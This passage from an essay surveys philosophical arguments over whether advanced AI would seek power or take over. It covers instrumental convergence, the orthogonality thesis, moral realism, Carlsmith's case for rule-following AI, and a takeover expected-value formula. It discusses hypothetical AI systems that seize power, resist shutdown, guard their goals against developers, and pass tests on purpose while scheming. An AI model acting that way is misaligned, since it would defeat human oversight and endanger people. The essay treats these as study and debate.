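The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also used decision theory to study agents with random desires in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow found that rationality alone biases their choices in certain ways, including towards keeping options open. But an agent that got rid of people would lose the options that depend on them, and a tendency to keep options is not a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow does not count power among the convergent goals. Gallow observes that if "power" just means being able to pursue your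 ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition, and saying so tells us nothing.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than this suggests, since neither thinks that rationality plus an unknown goal is enough to predict a takeover. Tarsney's simplest results are nearly true by definition, as he more or less admits, though they do imply that agents would take risks to gain power.

### From useful to catastrophic

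Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of his thesis. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which Bostrom infers from the first, is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Thorstad distinguishes both from a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires this stronger claim, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish it.

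Thorstad gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. But it is a much weaker reason for optimism about alien agents, because they might lack the kind of concerns that restrain him.

Whether the AI would be hostile then depends on how alien its goals are. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In one, the agent puts far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people. In the other, it may give that harm considerable weight, but it could produce so much of something else it values that the total outweighs any harm. Suppose an agent counts human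 disempowerment as a loss of a billion points and each paperclip as a gain of one. It would leave people alone if taking over let it make only a few million paperclips, but it would take over if it could make a trillion.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce goals this bad. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, it refused and explained why. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but poor evidence about what a much more powerful system would do, because a system with alien goals could also know the right answer.

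Sasha Cooper, whose criticism of the orthogonality thesis came up earlier, also criticises instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, published under the name Arepo (2026), Cooper argues that the concept belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before any evidence, that have rarely succeeded. In Cooper's view, its definition has always been murky, perhaps too murky to predict anything, and even on the most generous reading it has been a poor guide to how AI behaves. Cooper thinks people in AI safety still rely on it heavily, even to interpret an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

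Tarsney gives three exact definitions of a convergent goal and proves that some kinds of power satisfy each of them, so calling the idea "incoherent" is too strong. The complaint about prediction is harder to answer. Defenders can say that the thesis was always about highly capable agents with far-reaching plans, and that few such agents have existed. But if they dismiss every system that doesn't seek power as not capable enough, they can't count systems that do seek power as confirmation.

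A system might also seek power for reasons unrelated to its goals. Brad Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that training could give a model a habit of seeking power, either directly through rewards or through the character it takes on. If the model were also excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a hack served a larger plan, it might do serious damage pursuing a takeover that had no chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arise before the danger of a rational takeover. If Taylor is right, a machine could be unsafe even if power would be useless to it.

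### An alien that refuses

Carlsmith accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about alien motives. In his November 2025 essay, he thinks it plausible that the motives of systems built with current methods will be strange. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that if an agent's ideas about the best long-run future are even slightly wrong, and it pursues them as hard as possible, the result will be roughly worthless to people. What he denies is that developers need to build agents of that kind. (He was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself.)

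Yudkowsky calls an AI that people could safely leave in charge of the universe a sovereign AI, and it would need exactly the right values. Carlsmith would rather have an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, which he describes as roughly a corrigible AI. He adds that, by the logic of the usual argument, even a sovereign AI would take control, because it too could do more good with more power, though people would be happier with the result. On that logic, alien goals determine how bad the outcome is, but whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it is trying to shape the distant future.

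Carlsmith's proposal depends on the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. An agent that wants fewer lies might tell one lie now to prevent five later. An agent that refuses to lie considers only whether what it is about to say is a lie, and if so doesn't say it, even if it will tell five lies later as a result. Carlsmith wants AI systems to treat taking over, resisting shutdown and similar actions in the second way. They could still pursue distant outcomes, such as making money over ten years, but only as part of following someone's instructions.

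Such an agent could have odd concepts and still be safe. Carlsmith compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If refusing to violate honesty stops the first AI from taking over, refusing to violate schmonesty might well stop the second. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would probably also disagree about a few bizarre cases. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, Bob's slightly different idea of honesty gives you some reason to doubt him, but hardly a reason to expect him to lie.

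The comparison works because recognising something is easier than maximising it. A system with a slightly wrong idea of cats can pick out most photographs of cats, even unusual ones. If it searched all possible images for the most catlike, its mistakes would matter far more, because the search would find images that it wrongly rates as very catlike. Carlsmith thinks that refusing rogue actions is like recognising cats, whereas optimising the whole future is like searching for the most catlike image. He notes that people have argued for the fragility of human values, but he hasn't seen a similar argument that a small error in an agent's grounds for refusing would probably lead to a catastrophe.

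Some theorists object that a powerful agent could not stay like this, because others can exploit any agent that does not consistently maximise one utility function. For example, they could get it to pay for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started. Carlsmith is sceptical, because an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment while caring, each time, about not lying at that moment. Even if this puts the agent at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be small. He points out that energy and charm seem to do more for a person's success than immunity to clever sequences of bets.

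### What could still go wrong

Carlsmith concedes that his proposal leaves serious problems. An agent that wants some distant outcome very much will look for ways around the rules that restrict it. If it won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. Forbidding routes one at a time does little good if hundreds remain, and the same would be true if its rules were exactly those of a decent human being.

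It is also hard to decide how much weight a rule should have. An agent that gives honesty too little weight will lie when enough is at stake. If the weight is infinite, the agent may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says will turn out to be false, and be useless for anything else. Carlsmith thinks the weight has to be finite, so some imaginable gain will always exceed it.

An agent that never lies might still build another agent that does, though Carlsmith hopes it would refuse to do this too. Its ontology, the categories it uses to describe the world, might also change as it learned more, and a rule it had understood in the old terms might then no longer apply to anything. Carlsmith worries more generally that a highly intelligent mind may have a strong tendency to want to act for itself, so that people who tried to keep it obedient would always be working against its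 nature.

Developers also can't safely test what an AI would do with a real chance to take over. Alien motives make an AI harder to predict, and Carlsmith considers them an obvious way for scheming to arise. A schemer would pass any safer test on purpose. Carlsmith thinks the step from safe situations to dangerous ones might be fairly small if developers test each system thoroughly at its final level of ability before they give it dangerous options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the step to be enormous, because a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike anything in its training.

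Carlsmith ultimately disagrees with them about the odds. He hopes that moderately capable systems will follow instructions about as well as current ones, and that people can use these systems to find better methods before anyone builds a superintelligence. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human machines to turn down chances to take control.

### When conflict pays

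According to Carlsmith, whether an AI would try to take over depends on four things about its motives. They are how satisfied it would be with the best it could get otherwise, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it wants to avoid failure, and how averse it is to the act itself. One can put these into a simple calculation. Let C be the value to the machine of cooperating, S the value of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and I the cost that it attaches to trying. If it maximises expected value, it will try when its chance of success, p, satisfies

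p > (C − F + I) ÷ (S − F)

Suppose at first that S is 1, F is 0 and the machine has no aversion to taking over. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible might be able to make a thousandth as many under human control as it could with the whole Earth. C is then 0.001, and the machine will try to take over if its chance of success is greater than 0.1%. A machine that wants only a thousand paperclips has an equally alien goal, but if it is 99.9% sure of getting them under human control, it will try to take over only if its chance of success is greater than 99.9%.

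A goal can have limits without specifying an exact number. If each further paperclip mattered less to the machine than the one before, it might get most of what it wanted from a small share of the world's steel. A goal can also be limited in time, and a machine that cared only about the next hour would gain nothing from a plan that took a year. The scope of the goal matters too. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI harmless things it wants, such as a high score from a grader, as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. This could work well for an AI that wants a high score on the task in front of it, but one that wanted high scores for ever would have a reason to guard the grader against everyone, including the developers.

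Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that limits on an AI's goals would help. They expect an AI to have a great many preferences, at least one of them open-ended, so that it could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. Even a machine that wanted only a thousand paperclips could use more resources to become slightly surer that it had them. But a slight gain gives an AI reason to take over only if it outweighs the downsides of doing so, and Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat those downsides as negligible.

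Trying to take over would be very risky for a machine with rivals, working safeguards around it and a good deal to lose. An aversion to the act also helps, even if it is not absolute. If this aversion, I, is 0.2, even the insatiable paperclip maker will not try unless its chance of success, p, is more than about 20%. As the machine becomes more powerful, p rises and these protections weaken. When p is close to 1, even the machine with a modest goal has a reason to take over if doing so would make it slightly more certain of its thousand paperclips. Only something in its motives that counts against the act, such as concern for people or a refusal to do such things, could then stop it.

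## Whether intelligence would lead an agent to moral goals

Some philosophers think a superintelligence might come to care about people by itself, because it would work out what is right and then want to do it. This concern could restrain a machine that nothing else could stop. If so, the programmers' mistake in the paperclip story would be less serious, since the machine would eventually see that making paperclips did not justify sacrificing the Earth.

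### Three premises

The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Grasping a moral truth motivates an agent to act on it.

Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, torturing people for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The premise about motivation is a form of moral internalism, which holds that making a moral judgement involves being moved by it. Externalists think you could sincerely judge that you ought to give blood and feel no inclination to do it.

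Both views are common among philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey cited in Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27% would hold both views that the argument needs. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

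The argument is reassuring only if the moral motive would override the machine's other goals, and if doing what is right is compatible with keeping people alive. Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths. Bostrom allows that there may be some, but denies that a superintelligence would have to grasp them. Dung and Yudkowsky mainly dispute the claim about motivation.

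### Would it discover moral truths?

Parfit imagines a man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has this preference despite knowing that the pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label.

A man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays may need to be unusually good at planning, because once Tuesday arrives he cares about his present pain in the normal way. If he has booked an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a mild one on Wednesday, he can predict that he will try to cancel it that day, so he had better pay in advance and arrange for someone to hold him to it. More intelligence would help him carry out this plan but would not obviously make him give it up.

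If Parfit was right that the preference is still irrational, full rationality includes caring about the things one has reason to care about, as well as instrumental intelligence. Bostrom thinks it could also include the ability to grasp moral facts, which a superb planner might lack.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blog post, draws the opposite lesson from Parfit's man. It argues that a mind vastly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would be rational about ends as well as means. Such a mind would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and likewise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The post gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, but it still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

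(The post then raises its figure for realism to 92.5%, on the grounds that nothing would matter if realism were false, so we may as well bet on it. This is a mistake. A bet can be a good reason to act as if something were true, but it doesn't make it any more likely to be true.)

The main reason it gives for expecting moral insight is that a dangerous AI would be *generally* intelligent. Expecting such a mind to reason well about everything except morality would be as arbitrary as expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet it gave us a general ability to reason, which we used to see what was wrong with Parfit's man. An AI that took over the world would also need to know a lot of mathematics. If it could discover mathematical truths, which are not facts about physical objects, it should be able to discover moral truths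 too.

A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to get its mathematics right, because factories built on wrong sums will fall down. A false belief about what is good would not reduce the number of paperclips it makes. It has a reason to learn what people *think* is good, since this helps it to predict them, but no similar reason to find out whether they are correct. The Arbital entry makes the related argument that an agent unsure whether the sky is green or blue has a reason to check, but a paperclip maximiser does not expect to get more paperclips by letting some observation change what it wants.

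The agent might still discover moral truths by accident or out of curiosity. A commenter on the post doubted even this, and compared our basic moral assumptions to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. The postulate seemed self-evident until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. Likewise, there might be consistent moralities that an intelligent being could accept but we would find appalling.

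Some moral realists agree that reasoning might not lead an agent to the moral truth. They think that reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but that false moral beliefs could be perfectly coherent, so an agent that started with them might never reach the truth. Others think that reasoning can reveal new moral truths directly. The argument for moral convergence depends on both moral realism and something like this second view of reasoning.

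### Knowing what is right without caring

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Part of his case is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, designers could not easily remove morality from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. He does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral, so his suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, strictly read. But if most systems that became superintelligent also became moral, the risk of catastrophe would be much lower.

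Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no desire to act on them. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to replace that goal with a better one.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers moral goals from moral knowledge alone, but it doesn't fully answer Railton. Responding properly to someone else's pain takes more than noticing it. If Railton means that learning to be intelligent usually involves learning to care, his claim is about how minds develop, and only evidence about development can refute it.

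Dung then considers internalism, which in its strong version holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Many internalists accept only a weaker version, which covers people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet such a condition, and even if it did, other motives might outweigh the moral one. Dung therefore grants the strong version for the sake of argument and claims that it does not help either.

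The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice about what people ought to do but feels no inclination to do any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is really making moral judgements. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong.

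On this view, internalism defines what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. All bachelors are unmarried, but calling a man a bachelor won't stop him from getting married. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating, strong internalists can conclude that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

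A defender could answer that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgements lacks an important kind of knowledge, and so isn't superintelligent. The Arbital entry anticipates this answer. Refusing to call the machine intelligent while it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors doesn't make anyone safer, and neither does denying that it truly understands goodness when it can predict everything people will ever say about goodness. The defender would still have to show that such a machine must be worse at achieving its goals, and one cannot show that by defining "judgement" or "intelligence" differently.

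Someone can deny that moral truths motivate everyone without accepting relativism, the view that no morality is more correct than any other. A moral realist can consistently say that the paperclip maximiser does something terrible, and even that it knows this.

Dung also draws some positive evidence for orthogonality from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. Developers can train systems to be excellent at earning almost any kind of reward. Some video-game systems have learned to collect points in ways their designers didn't intend, such as moving in circles for ever, and they can be superhumanly good at such pointless behaviour.

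This evidence is limited because systems don't always adopt what earns the reward as their goal. The AI rewarded for collecting a coin, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead. The evidence also includes no video-game system that understood ethics and ignored it. Dung accepts that it is open whether almost any reward could train an AI to handle the wide range of real tasks that a superintelligence could. He argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. Neither Railton's suggestion nor internalism has yet shown this.

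### Aaronson's large angle

One can accept all of this and still think that greater intelligence makes good goals more likely. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson agrees that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks someone has usually had to work to separate intelligence and goals to this degree. He rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and accepts, at most, a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

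Statisticians can represent a correlation as the cosine of an angle, which gives the joke an exact meaning. At 90 degrees the correlation is zero. Aaronson gives no figure, but at 80 degrees, for example, the correlation would be about 0.17, and differences in intelligence would account for about 3% of the variation in how good agents' goals were. Intelligence could therefore tend to lead to better goals, but far too weakly to rely on.

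His main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening our sympathies and helping to end slavery. If knowledge did nothing for people's goals, we should prefer anyone with different values to stay ignorant, and he can't accept that. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replied that knowledge improves people who already have some moral goals. Learning that stealing makes its victims suffer may stop a child from stealing, but it won't stop a psychopath. If this is right, the history of education is little evidence about a machine that starts out with no concern for anyone.

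Aaronson also calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the thesis. In his view, the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people, whereas the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre, with exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. The example is less clear than he suggests. The Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, and many of the scientists who left Germany were fleeing Nazi persecution. The war is also a single example, and it involved only humans.

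His best point is about the usual story of the paperclip maximiser, in which the machine masters human moral philosophy so that it can deceive people, yet never uses any of it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." He adds that future AIs may not have a single fixed goal. ChatGPT doesn't obviously have one. If an AI had several goals and one was the pursuit of wisdom, he thinks, it would not harvest the iron from our blood to make paperclips.

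That seems plausible, but it relies on the AI starting with an admirable goal. Aaronson shows that moral reflection could have some effect even on a machine that was not designed to be morally exemplary. He put the chance of the race to build generative AI playing a central part in human extinction at about 2%, so he does not regard the danger as negligible.

### A dilemma about two kinds of intelligence

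Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true under a suitable reading of "intelligence", but that the two readings differ.

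The premise about control requires *general* intelligence, which is like our own but greater and includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a sensible way to spend a life, and could stop. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal without questioning it. If the two premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the argument is invalid.

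A defender of the argument can try using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises, but Müller and Cannon then see no reason to believe that a superintelligence would keep whatever goal it started with. They consider four possibilities: that it could not reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never change them, or that it would change them but not act on the new ones. They say all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

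If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, it isn't clear why the machine would be dangerous. The Go program AlphaGo plays far better than any human but isn't dangerous, because it evaluates nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon compare such a system to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out orders. A general, by contrast, has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The game-playing machines in stories of catastrophe behave like generals, because they realise that they can't win if someone turns them off, or that they could bribe their opponents.

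Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, it can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the argument. First, a defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to reflect on. They reply that people who warn about AI rarely state this assumption, let alone defend it. Second, the machine might see that its goal was bad but lack the motivation to change it, as Dung later argued. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible but say it needs substantial argument. They end by accepting that they may have gone wrong somewhere and that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could still do great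 damage.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, and he includes the ability to think about goals among those that could.

He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that we can. It would also act on whatever goals it had after reflecting, because AI researchers define a system's goal as what it acts towards. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goals, and he doubts that doing so would change them.

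Suppose someone asks a paperclip maximiser whether it would be better to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It judges the change by its current goal, and will nearly always find that keeping this goal leads to more paperclips. It can therefore reason competently about its goal and still keep it.

Häggström also answers the objection that there are thoughts the Go machine can't have. The machine can *consider* any thought that we can, but it may not come to believe it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false if "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", and the machine will correctly reject it. If the phrase means "less pleasure and more suffering", the machine can accept the claim without changing its behaviour,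 because it cares about winning and not about suffering.

This reply answers the charge of equivocation. One broad ability, to find effective means to an end by thinking about anything relevant, is enough to make a machine dangerous and is compatible with goals that people would find worthless. Müller and Cannon are right that a machine clever enough to bribe its opponent is clever enough to think about whether Go matters. However, their dilemma also requires that thinking about this would tend to change the machine's mind. Their evidence is that humans change their minds this way, but humans start with sympathy, conflicting desires and only a vague idea of what they want.

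The reply is less successful as a prediction, because it assumes an agent with one definite final goal that it also uses to judge goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but something more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable, narrow goals are possible. Training might well produce a system with a goal that allows for its own replacement, or with no definite goal at all.

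Häggström also accepts that his reply fails if the three premises about moral truth are correct. He calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", doubts that it is true, and notes that the universe would be very benign if it were. Since nobody can be certain, he thinks we should give it some probability and reduce our estimate of the risk accordingly. For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 30% chance should then put the overall risk at 14%.

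Even a superintelligence with moral goals might be dangerous to us, because the morally best outcome might not include our survival. As Häggström points out, Bostrom's 2014 book considers what would happen if pleasure were the only thing of value. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to convert all matter, including our brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people who could choose a machine's values would give nearly all of the accessible universe to pleasure and keep the Milky Way for themselves.

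### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its final goals. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry illustrates it with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he takes it, he will probably murder people. He thinks this would be very bad, so he refuses. He would be quite content with his new desires afterwards, but he decides by the values he has now.

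A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind for the same reason. Suppose it has ten days left and can make 100 objects a day. If it keeps its goal, it will make 1,000 paperclips. If it switches to wanting staplers at the end of the first day, it will make 100 paperclips and 900 staplers. Since it now cares only about paperclips, it prefers the first outcome and keeps its goal.

This reasoning depends on the agent judging the whole future by its present goal. An agent that judged each day by whatever goal it would have on that day would score both futures at 1,000 and have no reason to refuse. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), one commenter pointed out that such an agent would actually prefer to switch at once to a very easy goal.

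In the paper itself, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a different argument. They claim that abandoning a goal does not in itself mean failing to take the means to any goal the agent has. Imagine that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and does not press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. On this view, she has not been irrational about means on either day, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only once she no longer did.

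The critic who put this example to Southan replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she goes on wanting it. The critic seems right about agents that want a certain result, as Marian does. She wants the wall to end up blue, rather than to always be doing her best at whatever she currently wants.

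But an agent could care about something only while it wanted it, and such an agent would have no reason to protect its goals from change. Southan accepts that a superintelligence might keep its goals for reasons other than means-ends rationality, so the practical question is which kind of agent developers are likely to produce. Another commenter expected AIs to protect their values, because humans do and current systems seem to do so to some extent.

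### When reflection changes goals

Bostrom describes several situations in which an intelligent agent might deliberately change its final goals. If other agents can inspect its goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they trust it enough to make deals. If part of its goal takes a lot of resources to store and is almost certain never to matter, it might delete that part. It might also restate its goal after its ontology changes.

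Other agents may also care what its goals are, and may reward or punish it accordingly. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as a mountain. The paperclip maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its own goal. (An agent that followed a policy of never giving in to threats might refuse.)

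In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, so none of them is a reason to expect the new goal to be more moral. An AI might become honest because honesty served its old goal, but it could equally become vindictive because a reputation for revenge served that goal better.

The most hopeful of Bostrom's exceptions is an agent that has preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. People often have preferences like this. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. They may want to be someone who loves in that way, or they may want the life of a parent and accept that their values will change with it. Bostrom adds that we often let our values drift because we don't know exactly what they are.

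Dung suggests two possible reasons why a superintelligence might not revise its goals as people do. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise either. This seems too narrow, since most people also love their families for their own sake. Dung's second suggestion is that humans and AIs differ because many AI systems get their final goals from a training process that is independent of their reasoning. That may be true of a program that learns to maximise a game score, but it is less obviously true of a system that learned both to reason and to talk about values from the same human writing.

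An agent's reflection always starts from what it already cares about, but how far this determines its conclusions depends on how precise and consistent those concerns are. If an agent has a single, precise goal, such as making paperclips, almost any change to that goal will look like a loss. An agent with vague and conflicting concerns has to interpret them before it can judge changes by them, and interpreting them can change them. Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a murderer, for example, but he might gladly take one that made him more patient.

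If there are any moral truths, an agent that wanted to do whatever is right but wasn't sure what that was would have a strong reason to study ethics, just as a paperclip maximiser has reason to study metallurgy. A machine that cared only about itself would have no such reason. Even Southan, who denies that rational agents must preserve their goals, agreed that a pure egoist might want to remain one if moral realism were true.

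Many agents fall between these two kinds, and their reflection could end in different places. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis holds in full, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always ends at the correct morality. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, and then developers would need to find out which are good and start the machine near a good one. Starting with some decent values would not guarantee a good result. An agent that wanted to be compassionate and consistent might find that its compassion kept leading it into contradictions, and it could then give up compassion to become consistent.

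## The view that intelligence depends on its context

The arguments about moral knowledge and reflection treat an agent's intelligence and its goals as separate. Some critics object to this separation because they think intelligence works only through a body, a culture, an environment or a set of learned values, so nobody could build it on its own and add a goal afterwards. Proponents of this view, called context-embedded intelligence here, make three main claims, each of which counts against a different part of the argument for catastrophe.

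François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, claims that general problem-solving ability does not exist apart from an environment and a culture. If he is right, people may be unable to build a superintelligence, or a superintelligence may be unable to defeat them. His claim does not limit which goals an AI could have, since an ability that depends on its surroundings could still serve almost any purpose.

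The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen claim that a mind acquires its knowledge and values together. Their claim counts against the premise that a machine's intelligence would not determine its goals, and against the prediction that a machine that learned from human culture would have alien goals.

Heylighen also claims that only a living thing, which has something at stake, has goals of its own. If so, a machine would have no reason of its own to take control or resources from people.

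### Chollet's case against general intelligence

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, mainly argues against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would design a better one, which would then design an even better one. But several of its arguments concern intelligence in general. Yudkowsky answered them one by one in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI published.

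The most abstract of these arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. Suppose a coin has come up heads three times. Two sequences of four flips begin this way, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If every sequence counts equally, predicting either heads or tails will be right half the time. Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

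Yudkowsky replied that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds, because patterns in it tend to continue. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting coin flips, takes advantage of this:

chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. A fixed guess of 73% would be ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with other biases. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate only approaches one third, whereas a person soon predicts every flip. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than a fixed guess. All three would fail in a world without patterns, but the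 argument for catastrophe requires no more generality than this.

Chollet's examples are harder to dismiss. Much of what we call human intelligence is in books, tools and other people. Children who grow up in the wild can't acquire human language or behaviour when they return to civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet also suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor.

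Yudkowsky answered that a species comes to rely on whatever is always present in its environment. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop well without light, but this doesn't mean that the light contains the instructions for seeing. Human children have always had other humans around them, so there was no selection for a brain that could develop without company, but an engineer might be able to build one. Yudkowsky also expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

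Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that this shows little, because all human brains are nearly the same. The achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to whether any primate could reach the Moon. Adding more brains doesn't always help much either. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. But chess suits a lone genius unusually well, whereas nobody could find out whether a vaccine works just by thinking.

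In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, the philosophers Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Chollet's examples suggest that people owe most of their power to techne. But depending on culture would hold back only a machine that had no access to it, and language models have already learned from a large part of the written record.

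This dependence could still protect people for a while. A machine that needs power stations, chip factories and the people who run them would put itself at risk by getting rid of those people before it had replaced them. If Chollet is right that progress will come from civilisation as a whole rather than from one machine improving itself in isolation, people would also have longer to notice that something was wrong.

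### Mitchell on goals that develop with the mind

Mitchell's 2019 New York Times essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, criticised an example from Stuart Russell. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is given the goal of returning carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell doubts that anything so clever could be so obtuse. She argues that human intelligence is closely connected to emotions, desires and a sense of self. She also argues that if people ever built a machine with general intelligence, its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it became part of human society, and common sense and social judgement would restrain how it pursued them.

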